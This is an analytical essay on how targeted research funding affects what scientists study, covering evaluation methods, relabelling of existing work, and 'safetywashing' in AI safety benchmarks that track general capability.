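A researcher who moves to a new subject may find that her work gets less attention, even if she has the knowledge and equipment for it. Hill, Yin and colleagues found in *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (*Nature*, 2025) that research has less impact the further researchers move from their earlier work. This pivot penalty occurs across fields, career stages, levels of productivity, and collaboration and funding arrangements. They also found it in research on COVID-19, despite worldwide demand for work on the subject.

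In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous reviewer of an earlier version praised the data but thought other explanations were possible, including the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer. For example, if newcomers' papers take longer to find readers, an early citation count will make them look worse than they are. The reviewer also questioned the analysis's use of journals instead of fields and wanted more attention to the benefits of pivoting. Researchers may also be more likely to leave a subject when their work is going badly, in which case the penalty would partly reflect who moves.

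There is also evidence that researchers are rewarded for staying specialised. *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* compared the same researchers at different times and found that their papers had 25.7 per cent more citation impact when they were one standard deviation more specialised. The reward was smaller for people later in their careers and for those who published a lot, though specialising did no harm at any career stage studied. An established professor would therefore give up less by broadening her work than a junior colleague would.

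Zeng and colleagues found a related pattern among physicists. In the first twelve years of their careers, the most productive switched topics less than their peers, but later they switched more. Senior scientists may switch because they have large groups and secure funding, which let them try something new without abandoning the old, so the pattern doesn't mean that switching makes them productive. It is still mildly encouraging for a funder, because it suggests that successful senior researchers are not especially reluctant to move.

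The pivot penalty may also matter more to the researcher than to the funder. Nowak's university will look at her citations when it considers her for promotion, so a less noticed paper is a loss to her. The funder may not care, as long as the paper helps with the problem it wants solved. A grant can pay for her students and computing, but it can't easily make up for a reputation that has stopped growing.

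### Near moves and distant ones

Switching costs so much that grants can almost never move established researchers into distant fields. If it takes four times the money to get a typical scientist to switch from one monkey vaccine to another, no ordinary grant will turn a virologist into a neuroscientist. The pivot penalty also grows with distance, so the researchers who move furthest risk the most standing.

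The conclusion fails for near moves, because a call does not have to attract typical scientists. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), a summary of Myers's article, reports that being in the top percentile of similarity to a call had roughly 100 times as much effect on a scientist's chance of applying as being at the 80th percentile. Myers's own coefficients also imply that the effect rises steeply with similarity. The average chance of applying was 5.5 per 10,000, so a fall of 17.5 per 10,000 would take it well below zero. The effect therefore cannot be the same for everyone and must be concentrated among scientists whose work is already close to the call.

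In a pool of 140,000 scientists, the top percentile contains 1,400 people. Groups of targeted applications in Myers's productivity sample averaged about 25 applications and nine winners. A call can therefore fill its places many times over from the top percentile without attracting anyone from further away, so strong competition for a grant doesn't show that it has reached outsiders.

A targeted grant can still change the work of the researchers it does reach. Myers found that winning one significantly changed the direction of a scientist's research, though whether such changes last is a separate question. Nowak's project on unfamiliar hospital scans would be this kind of move, since she could keep most of her methods and her students would need months rather than years to catch up on the literature.

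Small changes of topic might also add up to a large one. A researcher who has spent three years on a neighbouring subject has new knowledge and new colleagues, so a topic that was once far from their work may now be closer. A field can also shift further than any of its members, as in the example of the physicists, if the researchers nearest to a neglected problem take it up and others take over the subjects they leave. Both processes are slow, and both depend on researchers staying in the subject that the first grant moved them to.

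Funders face a selection problem because the researchers who are cheapest to move are also the most likely to have been moving already. Someone in the top percentile of similarity may have a low switching cost partly because she had already made much of the switch before the call appeared, without the funder's help.

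## Whether the grant causes the change

Three recent studies tried to measure how much grants change what researchers study, and their results seem to conflict. In Sweden, researchers who applied for targeted grants moved toward the funder's subject whether or not they won. In American energy research, scientists who got a grant moved further than similar scientists without one. In Norway and Switzerland, there was no clear sign that researchers with targeted grants changed subject more than those with open grants. Each study compared its grantees with a different group, which may explain much of the conflict.

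### Losing applicants in Sweden

The independent Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research spends about 600 million kronor (roughly $63 million) a year on science, engineering and medicine. Each year it publishes two or three calls for proposals in new or emerging fields. Mancuso and Broström obtained its records for the 21 calls held between 2011 and 2018. The subjects ranged from infection biology to metal extraction, and several were in computing, including big data and cybersecurity. The foundation received 1,234 applications from 931 researchers. Its panel screened out about half and sent the rest to outside reviewers. The foundation funded 152, about one in eight of all applications.

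Because the records include unsuccessful applicants, Mancuso and Broström could look for two effects. The funding effect is the change in research direction caused by receiving the money, since a winner has promised the funder certain work and can now pay people to do it. The application effect is the change caused by preparing an application, whether or not it wins. To write a convincing proposal on unfamiliar hospital scans, Petra Nowak would have to read the literature and find a radiologist to work with. If she lost, she would still have the idea and the radiologist, and she could take the proposal to another funder or use her company gift to try a cheaper version.

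Over the five years after the call, rejected applicants moved toward it by 0.116 standard deviations more than matched researchers who hadn't applied. This would not happen if only the money mattered. The figure for all applicants was 0.123. Winners moved 0.016 standard deviations less than rejected applicants, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

These are small shifts. If the scores followed a bell curve, a move of 0.123 standard deviations would take a researcher from the middle of the pool to about the 55th percentile. Judging by the baseline in the regressions, the applicants started about two-thirds of a standard deviation above the middle, so a typical move was more like going from the 75th percentile to the 79th. Most of their closeness to the subject predated the call. The average could also hide a lot of variation, since it would be the same if one applicant in eight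 moved by a full standard deviation and the rest did not move.

The null result on funding is more informative than null results often are. With a standard error of 0.03, the data fit winners moving anywhere from about 0.075 less than losers to about 0.045 more. A funding effect as large as the supposed application effect would be hard to reconcile with that range. However, there were so few winners that Mancuso and Broström had to match them with losers from any of the 21 calls, so a winner in cybersecurity might have been compared with someone who had applied to study materials.

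They also checked whether winners' papers on the subject had come out late. The gap between applicants and non-applicants stopped growing around the third year after the call, and there was no sign of a late rise.

The money may have added nothing because the panel favoured projects that were already under way, so winners soon finished them and turned to something new. The foundation may also have done little to hold winners to the subject. Mancuso and Broström found some signs that younger men who won moved away from the call's topic compared with younger men who lost, but the estimate is weak and could be due to chance, since they tested a dozen traits. They suggest that the grants worked rather like prizes, rewarding researchers who were already well placed in a field the funder wanted to promote.

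Another explanation is that the losers found money elsewhere. Mancuso and Broström expect that many did, including from open grants. If so, they were comparing researchers funded by the foundation with researchers funded by others to do similar work. The result would then mean that the foundation's money was replaceable, but funding could still matter. Funding from other sources might also help explain why Myers, making the same comparison among American medical researchers, found that winners did move further than losers, at least for a time. Mancuso and Broström point instead to differences in field, funder and method of measuring similarity.

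If the application effect is real, most of the foundation's influence was on people it never paid. Seven in eight applications failed, and the rejected applicants moved about as far as the winners, so they accounted for about seven-eighths of the total movement. The foundation still had to offer grants to have this influence, since few people would write a proposal without a chance of winning. But the number of serious applicants would then matter at least as much as the number of grants.

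### Were the applicants already moving?

The Swedish results are also what one would expect if the call had no effect. Suppose some researchers in a field have recently become interested in cybersecurity. When a call on cybersecurity appears, they apply because they already have ideas for it. Whether or not they win, they publish more on cybersecurity over the next five years than colleagues who never had the interest. This would produce a large difference between applicants and non-applicants and none between winners and losers, which is what Mancuso and Broström found.

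They acknowledge that some applicants probably proposed work they had already begun, but think this happened less than it would with open grants, because a targeted call leaves less room to fit a proposal to existing work. This argument isn't very strong. About 6,100 researchers could have applied to a typical call, and fewer than one in a hundred did. With a pool that large, a funder can fill even a narrow call with people who had already started on the subject.

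Applicants and their matched controls had similar records before the call, but that doesn't establish whether the grant caused the change either. Someone who took up the subject a year before the call might publish nothing on it until a year after. Mancuso and Broström rely on the same delay when they treat papers published in the year after the call as too early to come from the grant.

The first round of screening offers a partial test. If preparing a proposal is what changes people, those who put most into it should change most, and they should also be more likely to get past the panel. Rejected applicants who reached outside review moved 0.141 more than non-applicants, while those screened out earlier moved 0.118 more. Mancuso and Broström see a slight sign here that effort matters. But each figure has a standard error of 0.03, so the gap could easily be chance, and if so the result fits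 researchers who were moving anyway at least as well. (Both figures are higher than the 0.116 for all rejected applicants together, which is possible because each comparison used a different set of matched controls. Differences of about 0.02 evidently depend on details of the method.)

Rejected applicants also increased their total output, by nearly 10 per cent of the baseline compared with non-applicants, which is a reason to doubt the application effect. It isn't obvious why losing a competition would make people publish more. A simpler explanation is that growing research groups both publish more and apply for more grants. If matching did not capture that growth, it may well have missed changes in the applicants' research direction too.

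The application effect may be real, though, because applicants gain collaborators. Ayoubi, Pezzoni and Visentin (2019), whose work Mancuso and Broström build on, followed 775 applicants to a Swiss programme for collaboration between disciplines. Compared with similar researchers who had not applied, applicants published more, wrote papers with their co-applicants, and drew on a wider range of earlier research, whether or not they won. Their papers were cited less on average, as one might expect of newcomers to a field. The papers with co-applicants are good evidence that applying leads to collaboration because they connect later work to the application, but two people who apply together may have been planning to work together anyway.

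In the working paper of the Swedish study, Mancuso and Broström concluded that issuing a call was enough to stimulate new ideas and networks. They were more cautious about cause in the published version, which seems right. The study provides good evidence that this foundation's money did not move winners further than losers, but much weaker evidence that the call moved either group.

### American energy research

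*Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research* (Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues, 2026) studies clean energy grants from the US Department of Energy and NSF. The Sloan Foundation, which funded research on this subject by two of the team, wanted to know who does the work when an agency announces an initiative in a new area. Established researchers may switch from other subjects, which speeds up the new area but slows the ones they leave, or new people may enter the field.

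Popp and colleagues used text analysis to measure how close the publications of funded scientists and matched controls were to the topic of the grant. After the grant, funded scientists moved closer to the topic than their controls did. The effect was largest for the Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), a Department of Energy agency that explicitly tries to bring new scientists into clean energy. General calls, such as those from NSF's traditional directorates, produced less movement. The team concludes that agencies can attract new researchers to a topic.

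A comparison with matched controls cannot isolate the effect of funding, even though this result looks like the funding effect that was missing in Sweden. If the controls did not apply, the difference between the groups combines the effects of receiving the money, preparing a proposal, and any greater interest that led the grantees to apply.

Mancuso and Broström would have reached a similar answer from the Swedish data if they had ignored rejected applicants. Rejected applicants moved 0.116 more than non-applicants, and winners moved 0.016 less than rejected applicants, which suggests that winners moved about 0.10 more than non-applicants. A study that compared only winners with non-applicants could have reported that targeted grants change what scientists work on, and its data would not have shown that rejected applicants had changed as much.

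The two studies also measured closeness to different things. Mancuso and Broström used the call, which is usually broad, whereas Popp and colleagues used the topic of the grant. A scientist who wins money for a new type of battery and then publishes on it moves closer to the topic of her grant, but her control never promised to work on that battery. Almost any grant would produce some movement of this kind, including an open one on a subject the scientist chose herself.

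For this reason, the differences between the energy programmes are more persuasive than the average effect. Scientists with general NSF grants also have money and have also promised certain work, but they moved less than those with ARPA-E grants. ARPA-E's effort to recruit newcomers is an obvious possible explanation for the difference.

However, part of the difference may be arithmetic. Suppose similarity runs from 0 to 1. An energy specialist who starts at 0.8 can rise by at most 0.2, while a newcomer who starts at 0.1 could rise by 0.3 and still be further from the topic than the specialist. A programme that picks newcomers will tend to show more movement because its grantees have further to go. It may also pick people who have just decided to enter clean energy and would have done so without the grant.

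Even so, the ARPA-E result is the most encouraging of the three for a funder who hopes to recruit outsiders. In Myers's study of NIH, calls mostly drew scientists whose work was already close to the subject, so most of them didn't have to change topics much. ARPA-E's grantees seem to have changed topics more, though the grants may not have been the cause.

### Norway and Switzerland

RoRI's study used holders of open grants as the comparison group. Brady and colleagues described the data in 2025, which then came from three funders: the national research funders of Norway and Switzerland, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark. The data included more than 10,000 grants from 100 targeted programmes and more than 80,000 from 70 open ones. The findings published in 2026 cover only Norway and Switzerland.

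The team used citations to sort publications into topics. RoRI's *Research funding landscape analysis* describes a classification with more than 4,000 topics. For each grant, the team estimated how likely the lead researcher was to publish on each topic before and after the award, and took the difference. Most researchers have no papers on nearly all of the topics, so one stray paper can look like a new line of research. The team therefore used a statistical method that pulls extreme estimates based on very few papers toward more ordinary values. They then added up the changes across topics and compared the totals for targeted and open grants.

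RoRI found no clear evidence that targeted grants led to larger or more abrupt changes of topic. Researchers changed topic gradually, and to a similar extent, with both kinds of grant. Brady and colleagues earlier reported preliminary signs of a "close alignment" between targeted funding and what researchers published. The two findings are compatible, because if a programme on water management funds people who already study water, their papers will match the programme closely and their topics will hardly change.

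The news service Science|Business went further than the study when it reported that targeted calls have no longer-term effect on what scientists study. RoRI says its findings do not suggest that targeted funding is ineffective, and that the effect depends on the programme. Funders use the word "targeted" for programmes with very different aims and designs, so the average effect could be small even if a few work well. If ten programmes in a hundred each moved 20 per cent of their grantees' papers to a new topic and the other ninety moved none, the average would be 2 per cent, which a study could easily miss.

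The main findings are about how much researchers changed topic, while a funder usually cares more about which topic they changed to. RoRI's project set out to test whether the shifts matched the programmes' goals, but similar amounts of change can't show whether they did.

Even with open grants as the comparison, the result is not the same everywhere. Madsen and Nielsen, in *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?*, found that researchers in Britain changed topic more under targeted grants than under open ones. In *Was bewirkt die thematische Forschungsförderung?* (2026), a review for the Swiss Science Council, Sven Hug concludes from these and other studies that targeted funding can steer research, though not always or lastingly. Hug finds the effects clearest in how researchers apply, describe their projects and organise their work, and less clear in what they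 publish.

### One set of numbers, three results

An invented example shows how all three results could come from the same programme. Suppose a funder issues a call for research on detecting unfamiliar inputs, and an evaluator follows four groups of researchers. Beforehand, each group has 90 per cent of its papers on its usual subjects and 10 per cent on the subject of the call. Five years later, the percentages are as follows:

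| Group | Usual subjects | Subject of the call | Other new subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winners of the targeted grant | 70 | 25 | 5 |
| Rejected applicants | 70 | 25 | 5 |
| Matched non-applicants | 85 | 12 | 3 |
| Holders of open grants | 70 | 12 | 18 |

An evaluator using the Swedish method would look at the share of researchers' work that is on the subject of the call. That share rose by 15 points among applicants and by 2 among non-applicants, a difference of 13 points. But it rose by 15 points among both winners and rejected applicants, so the grant seems to have added nothing.

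An evaluator using the energy study's method would compare winners only with the matched non-applicants. The winners moved 13 points further, so the grant seems to have worked.

RoRI's method would add up all changes of topic. Targeted winners and holders of open grants both moved 20 per cent of their papers away from their usual subjects, so targeting seems to have made no difference to how much people changed topic. But an evaluator who looked only at the subject of the call would have found the targeted winners 13 points ahead.

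These calculations are all valid, but they measure different things. Comparing winners with rejected applicants shows what this grant adds for people who have already applied, provided the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. Comparing winners with non-applicants shows how far the funded group has moved away from its peers, whatever the reason. The comparison with open grants shows what choosing the subject adds when the researcher would get a grant either way. A funder deciding whether to run a programme at all instead needs to know how much less work on the subject there would have been without it.

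We cannot get that answer from the table, because at least three different histories could have produced its figures. In the first, preparing the proposals made the difference, and without the call the applicants would have ended up at 12 per cent, like the non-applicants. In the second, the applicants would have reached 25 per cent even without the call. In the third, money was essential, but the unsuccessful applicants raised it from other funders and did the same work. In that case, the programme's grants made little difference to the winners, who could probably have found the money elsewhere too.

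The effect of the grants could still differ across the three real studies, which cover different fields and countries. ARPA-E may be better than the Swedish foundation at moving people. The example shows only that the results can be explained without assuming this. The best-supported finding across the three is that people who receive targeted grants tend to be close to the funder's subject and may move closer to it. The evidence that the money causes them to move is much weaker and comes mostly from the differences between the American energy programmes.

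### What drawing lots would add

The usual way to test whether grants cause a change is to assign them at random. Funders can do this and still judge proposals on merit by using partial randomisation. Reviewers reject the weak proposals and may fund the very best outright, and the funder draws lots among the rest. RoRI has published a checklist for funders who want to try partial randomisation, and work on whether full randomised trials of research funding are feasible.

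Drawing lots removes the panel's influence over who wins. In the Swedish study, the panel could have hidden a real funding effect by choosing people who were less inclined to move. Suppose it prefers professors with large groups and many commitments. Without the grant, the share of their papers on the call's subject would have risen from 10 to 15 per cent, and the grant adds another 10 points, bringing it to 25. The losers have fewer commitments and reach 25 per cent without the grant. An evaluator would see no difference between the groups and conclude that the money did nothing. If the winners were drawn by lot, both groups would contain the same mix of people on average, and the 10-point effect would appear.

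A lottery in one call would often be too small to be conclusive because researchers vary a great deal. Suppose individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points. With 50 winners and 50 losers, the standard error of the difference is 20 × √(1/50 + 1/50), or 4 points, so an evaluator would detect a true effect of 10 points only about 70% of the time. Combining four such calls would halve the standard error to 2 points and make detection almost certain.

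Applicants who lose a grant lottery can still raise money elsewhere, so comparing them with the winners would measure what this grant adds to the other funding available. The funder needs to know that to decide whether to make the grant. To learn whether funding in general moves researchers into safety work, the evaluator would also have to record how much the losers raised elsewhere.

If a funder won't award grants by lottery, an evaluator can compare applicants whose review scores fell just above and just below the funding cut-off. The two groups are likely to be similar, since a slightly more generous reviewer might have reversed the outcome. Benavente and co-authors (2012), whom Mancuso and Broström cite, used this method on Chile's national research fund and found that winners published about two more papers over six years. The method would also work for testing whether grants change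 what researchers study. It requires many applicants near the cut-off, and it measures the effect only for those applicants.

Neither method can detect an effect of applying, because everyone in the comparison has applied. A lottery would show no difference between winners and losers in any of the three histories behind the table. To tell whether a call changed people or merely attracted them, a funder has to randomise something before people apply.

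A funder could send personal invitations to half of the eligible researchers, chosen at random. Suppose 12 per cent of those invited apply, compared with 2 per cent of the others, and suppose applying raises the share of a researcher's work that is on AI safety by 13 percentage points. The invitations then produce 10 extra applicants per 100 people invited, so the average share in the invited group will be 1.3 points higher (0.10 × 13). An evaluator would observe the 1.3-point difference and divide it by 0.10 to recover the 13-point effect. If the applicants had been moving into AI safety anyway, the two groups would end up with the same average, even though more of the invited group had applied. The calculation assumes that an invitation has no effect on people who ignore it.

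A difference of 1.3 points is hard to detect among people whose changes vary by 20 points. A study would need about 3,700 researchers in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, or 7,400 in all, which is more than the typical Swedish pool. The invitations would also have to be unusually effective, since fewer than 1 per cent of the Swedish pool applied. If they raised applications by only 1 percentage point, the study would have to be a hundred times larger.

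Alternatively, a funder could randomise the subjects. It would list, say, forty neglected problems it would be happy to fund, issue calls on twenty chosen at random, and track the amount of research on all forty. This would capture the effects of receiving the money, of applying, and of merely reading the call, so it comes closest to measuring how much research would not have happened without the programme. But at the Swedish foundation's rate of two or three calls a year, issuing all twenty would take about eight years.

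## Old research under a new name

If scientists have begun describing their existing work in a funder's terms, a count of research on the funder's subject will be too high. But critics of relabelling use the word for several different things, some of which are worth funding.

### Four things people call relabelling

Petra Nowak could use the funder's terms only in her proposal. She might promise to study how classifiers handle unfamiliar hospital scans, win the grant, and then publish five papers on training methods with no mention of scans. An evaluator can test for this by sorting proposals and papers into the same subject categories and checking how often they differ. Research often departs from its plan, so some difference is normal, and it helps to compare the rate with that for open grants, where applicants didn't have to fit their proposals to a set subject.

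A grantee could also use safety terms in papers she would have written anyway, which would probably mislead a text model. An evaluator could instead remove the titles, abstracts and introductions, mix the papers with some of her older ones, and ask a specialist to pick out those she wrote under the grant. If the specialist can't tell them apart, probably only her description of the research has changed.

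Critics sometimes also complain of relabelling when a researcher applies an old method to a new problem. Suppose Nowak takes a detector she built for photographs and tries it on hospital scans. It might fail because a diseased lung looks much more like a healthy one than a cat looks like a lorry, and that failure would be worth knowing about. The test is whether the new setting could have changed her conclusions. It probably could have if she needed real scans, a radiologist's judgement and a new measure of success. The application is superficial if she just added one line to a table of results and would have drawn the same conclusions whatever it contained.

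Finally, the new label may be correct. Nowak's old papers on accuracy may be relevant to safety even though she didn't have safety in mind when she wrote them. To test this, an evaluator should ignore what the author says about the work and check whether people working on the safety problem can use it. The answer may differ between papers. Gains in accuracy seem to help detection only up to a point, so the safety label might fit Nowak's early papers but not her recent ones.

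### What scientists tell interviewers

For *The art of getting funded*, Laudel (2006) interviewed experimental physicists at Australian and German universities about how they coped with their growing dependence on outside money. The physicists had strategies for choosing funders and adapting their research to them. These strategies differed between the two countries, which had different funding conditions, and between top scientists and the rest. Adapting affected the content of the research, including its quality and originality, and not just its wording.

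In a later chapter, *Researchers' responses to their funding situation*, Laudel (2023) sorts such strategies into four groups: changing the supply of resources, acquiring them, using them, and adapting the content of research. A targeted funder hopes for the last. But a professor who needs money can also look for another funder, write a more persuasive proposal, or move funds between projects, all without changing her research.

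Researchers seem both to relabel their existing work and to change what they study. Gläser and Laudel (2016), in *Governing Science*, reviewed the few studies that had tried to identify changes in research topics caused by research councils. They found that "window dressing" played an important part in attempts to win money, but that funders' priorities also influenced what people studied, generally pushing them toward applied, mainstream and low-risk topics. A more recent Danish study, *Maneuvering through a Changing Funding Terrain*, found that biomedical researchers felt considerable pressure to adapt their work to what funders wanted.

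Competitive grants can also make it harder to change subject, because reviewers prefer proposals that build on the applicant's earlier work. Gläser and Laudel report that researchers get around this by "bootlegging", or starting new work with money from an existing grant. Nowak might run her first experiments on unfamiliar scans with money meant for image recognition, then use the results to win a safety grant. An evaluator who sorted her papers by the grants they acknowledge would date her change of direction too late and credit it to the wrong funder.

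Whether researchers relabel existing work may depend on how much other money they have. Gläser and Laudel describe Leydesdorff and Gauthier's 1996 comparison of how Dutch and Canadian scientists responded to national priority programmes. The Dutch used the programmes to expand work in the chosen specialties, whereas the Canadians seem to have used them to fund work they were already doing. Leydesdorff and Gauthier attributed the difference partly to the Dutch scientists' general funding, which let them take on additional research. The Canadians needed the new money to keep existing projects going. If this is right, a funder should expect the most relabelling from groups that are short of money.

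Interviews are an imperfect way to tell whether scientists have changed their research or only how they describe it. A scientist who is proud of her independence may dismiss a real change as cosmetic, and one who wants to seem responsive may present a cosmetic change as real. Successful applicants can also misjudge what a funder wants. *How scientists interpret and address funding criteria* (O'Kane, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that successful applicants sometimes did too much to satisfy the stated criteria, with undesirable side effects.

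### Nanotechnology

Nanotechnology, the study of structures between 1 and 100 billionths of a metre across, is probably the best-known case of alleged relabelling. In 2003 the US Congress earmarked $2.4 billion for a national initiative, and critics soon complained about how scientists used the name. "Work that scientists have been doing for decades is now being relabeled nanotechnology," Eric Drexler said in *"Nano" a Gigantic Label*, an article on Military.com. Mark Ratner, who had written an introduction to the field, said that scientists were dressing up small-scale chemistry, biology and materials science as nanotechnology. Drexler was not neutral, because he had popularised the word in the 1980s to describe tiny machines built atom by atom, and little if any of the new money was going to that project.

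The publication record provides better evidence. Milojević (2012), in *Multidisciplinary Cognitive Content Of Nanoscience and Nanotechnology*, analysed the titles of 287,106 articles from 1981 to 2004, a period when the number published each year grew more than twentyfold. Milojević classified each article by the discipline of its journal. Of the articles from 2000 to 2004, only about 5 per cent appeared in journals devoted to nanotechnology. Another 16 per cent appeared in journals of condensed matter and applied physics, and most of the rest in journals of materials science, chemistry and other branches of physics. Gläser and Laudel cite a separate study of materials science, nanotechnology and synthetic biology, which found that researchers remained firmly rooted in their original disciplines.

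We would expect this if physicists and chemists had continued their old work under a new name, but also if there were really new problems that needed expertise from many fields. We therefore can't tell which happened from the choice of journal.

Some of the twentyfold growth may reflect a change of vocabulary, because Milojević included only articles with recognised nanotechnology terms in their titles. If a chemist published a paper on "fine gold particles" in 1990 and a very similar one on "gold nanoparticles" in 2002, only the later paper would be in the data, and it would look like growth. How much of the increase came from such changes can't be determined from the titles alone.

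Two of Milojević's findings suggest that relabelling for money does not fully explain the growth of nanotechnology. Slightly more than half of the articles came out before 2000, so the field was already large before Congress made its big commitment. One of the main subjects after 1998 was carbon nanotubes, tiny cylinders of carbon that few scientists had studied before the 1990s, so papers on them are unlikely to be old projects with new titles. Milojević also mentions earlier work that credits new instruments with a crucial role in the field's development. Scientists may have taken up nanotechnology because they could suddenly see and handle much smaller things.

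Gläser and Laudel have little doubt that targeted funding produces more research on the intended subjects as well as window dressing. They add that far less is known about how the research itself changes. For nanotechnology, the complaints were probably true of many individual projects but not of the field as a whole.

### What projects promise and what they publish

Health research offers a more direct comparison between proposals and papers. In *Evolution of public funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (2023; final journal version 2026), Fajardo-Ortiz, Thijs and colleagues examined 26,510 projects funded by the European Union and NIH. They sorted the project descriptions, and then the resulting publications, into five levels, from basic biomedical research on cells and molecules to research on health policy and management.

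The EU had been trying to move its collaborative health programme, which funds projects through targeted calls, closer to patients and health systems. Judging by the project descriptions, it succeeded. Projects from 2008 to 2014 were spread fairly evenly over most of the levels of research. In the next programme, from 2015 to 2021, more than a third were about policy and management and less than 5 per cent were basic biomedical research. The publications shifted in the same direction, but not as far, and a substantial share of them were still basic biomedical research.

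The study also included European open grants in the life sciences, which help show how much of this gap is normal. Basic biomedical research made up more than 80 per cent of those projects and more than 70 per cent of their publications, and both shares hardly changed between the periods. Descriptions and papers therefore agreed fairly well when applicants did not have to fit a set subject. This is what one would expect if targeted calls encourage people to exaggerate how applied their work is.

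But the gap could also appear without any exaggeration, because projects differ in how many papers they produce. Suppose a programme funds 19 policy projects that publish two papers each and one basic research project in a laboratory that publishes 38. Basic research then accounts for 5 per cent of the projects but half of the papers, even though every team did the work it proposed. The classification method may also have contributed to the gap. Fajardo-Ortiz and colleagues trained one program on project descriptions and another on publications. The first agreed with experts 82 per cent of the time, and the second about 95 per cent.

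The study attributes the gap between proposals and papers to applied research's dependence on basic research and to journals' continuing preference for basic findings. It does not accuse anyone of misrepresentation, and it warns that proposals and papers are different kinds of document. It also compares whole programmes, so it can't show whether any individual scientist changed direction. Still, a funder who had looked only at its project descriptions would have greatly overestimated how much the published research had changed.

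### The falling cost of rewording

Rewriting a proposal to suit a funding call used to take time, because the applicant had to learn how people in the other field described their problems or find a colleague who knew. A language model can now use an old proposal and the text of a call to produce a fluent new version in minutes.

Many applicants already use these tools. Naser (2026), in *LLM Signals in Funded Grants*, searched 221,425 abstracts of funded grants for 68 words and phrases that language models tend to overuse. After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, the frequency of these terms rose by 52 per cent in abstracts from NSF, 27 per cent in those from NIH and 54 per cent in those from UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public funder. Computer science was among the NSF fields with the largest increases. Sentence and abstract lengths barely changed.

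Naser estimates that at least 4 to 8 per cent of funded NSF abstracts since then had substantial help from a language model. The true figure could be much higher, since newer models may use fewer of the telltale words. The counts also do not show what applicants used the model for, and some were no doubt correcting their English, which is harmless.

When language models make it easy to reword a proposal, its vocabulary is weaker evidence of what the applicant intends to do. Easy rewording may also weaken any effect that applying has on a researcher's direction, because someone who has a model adapt an old proposal can skip the reading and new contacts that might have changed her direction.

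### Safetywashing

In AI, Ren and colleagues call this kind of relabelling "safetywashing", meaning that advances in capability are presented as advances in safety. They suggest three causes: people assume that whatever well-known safety researchers do is safety research, companies want to look responsible, and applicants frame capability work as safety to appeal to funders. The third cause is a conjecture, because they did not examine any grant applications. They measured whether capability work would count as progress on common safety benchmarks.

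Their method has three steps:

1. Take the scores of 26 chat models on twelve ordinary capability tests and rescale each test so that its average is 0 and its variance is 1.
2. Combine the rescaled scores z₁ to z₁₂ into one capability score, w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂. The weights, whose squares add up to 1, are the ones that spread the models out as widely as possible.
3. Rank the models by capability and by their results on a safety benchmark, and calculate how closely the two rankings agree.

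The single capability score accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the twelve tests. In the third step, a correlation of 100 per cent means that the two rankings are identical, and −100 per cent means that one is the reverse of the other. If both lists ranked five models in the same order except that the top two were swapped, the correlation would be 90 per cent. Ren and colleagues counted anything below 40 per cent as low.

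About half of the safety benchmarks followed general capability closely. The subject of a benchmark was a poor guide to whether it would, since two benchmarks on the same subject could give opposite results:

| Subject | Closely tied to capability | Not closely tied to capability |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | Recognising right and wrong in everyday situations (82.2%) | Behaving well in text adventure games (−49.9%) |
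| Social bias | Questions whose text supplies the answer (76.8%) | Questions whose text leaves the answer open (−37.3%) |
| Difficult images | Naturally confusing photographs (97.9%) | Images altered to fool the classifier (−41.8%) |
| Confidence of image classifiers | Brier score (98.5%) | Calibration error (15.2%) |

(For the two rows on images, the measure of capability was accuracy on a standard recognition test.)

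The last row shows how a researcher could safetywash without reporting a single false number. A classifier is well calibrated if it is right as often as its stated confidence implies, which matters when a doctor has to decide whether to trust it. One common measure, the Brier score, is based on the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. In simplified form, for a classifier that is right with probability p when it states a confidence of c, the average is:

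(p − c)² + p(1 − p)

The first term is the calibration error. The second depends only on how often the classifier is right. Suppose one classifier is always 70 per cent confident and right 70 per cent of the time, and another is always 95 per cent confident and right 95 per cent of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the first term is 0 for each. But their Brier scores are 0.21 (0.7 × 0.3) and about 0.05 (0.95 × 0.05). If Nowak made her classifiers more accurate and reported the Brier score, ordinary recognition research would look like a large advance in calibration.

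A high correlation does not prove that a particular project is safetywashing. Suppose classifiers that are 80 per cent accurate typically score 60 on some safety benchmark, and those that are 85 per cent accurate typically score 70. A project that raises both accuracy and the safety score by these amounts has only followed the trend, but one that reaches 70 while accuracy stays at 80 per cent has made a gain that general progress would not have produced. Ren and colleagues call this differential progress, and a funder could ask applicants to show it by comparing models of equal capability.

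Researchers who work on detecting unfamiliar inputs often do this already, by testing different detectors on the same model. Ren and colleagues doubt that this practice lasts once a benchmark becomes popular, because improving the model is an easy way to get a better score. They have no figure for detecting unfamiliar inputs, the subject of Nowak's grant, because they did not analyse benchmarks for it.

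Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation with capability is not enough to make a benchmark useful. A benchmark that gave models random scores would have no systematic relationship with either capability or safety.

### How well the numbers have held up

The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, and the correlations may be different for current ones. The team acknowledged this in *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary it posted online. Truthfulness, for example, had seemed less closely tied to capability among weaker models. The team also conceded there that a high correlation may mean that a benchmark fails to capture the safety property it was designed to measure, in which case the property itself could still be distinct from capability.

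The correlations also depend on how developers built their models. Newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training. Scores on a safety benchmark could therefore rise with capability across a set of models even if capability by itself did not make models safer.

Later work on AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks, suggests that such correlations are fragile. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models. In one, models judge whether records of an agent's behaviour are safe or unsafe. Their ability to recognise the safe records correlated at 0.85 with general knowledge across the first nine models, but at only 0.16 across twenty. Ren and colleagues used a similar number of models, so small differences between their correlations mean little, though 98 and −42 per cent are too far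 apart for this to matter much.

The correlation with general knowledge also depended heavily on the metric. On the same benchmark and the same twenty models, it was 0.76 for the official score and 0.16 for recognising safe records. The official score also had a serious flaw. Because about 53 per cent of the records were unsafe, a program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 real models. A funder who relied on that score could reward a system that made no judgement.

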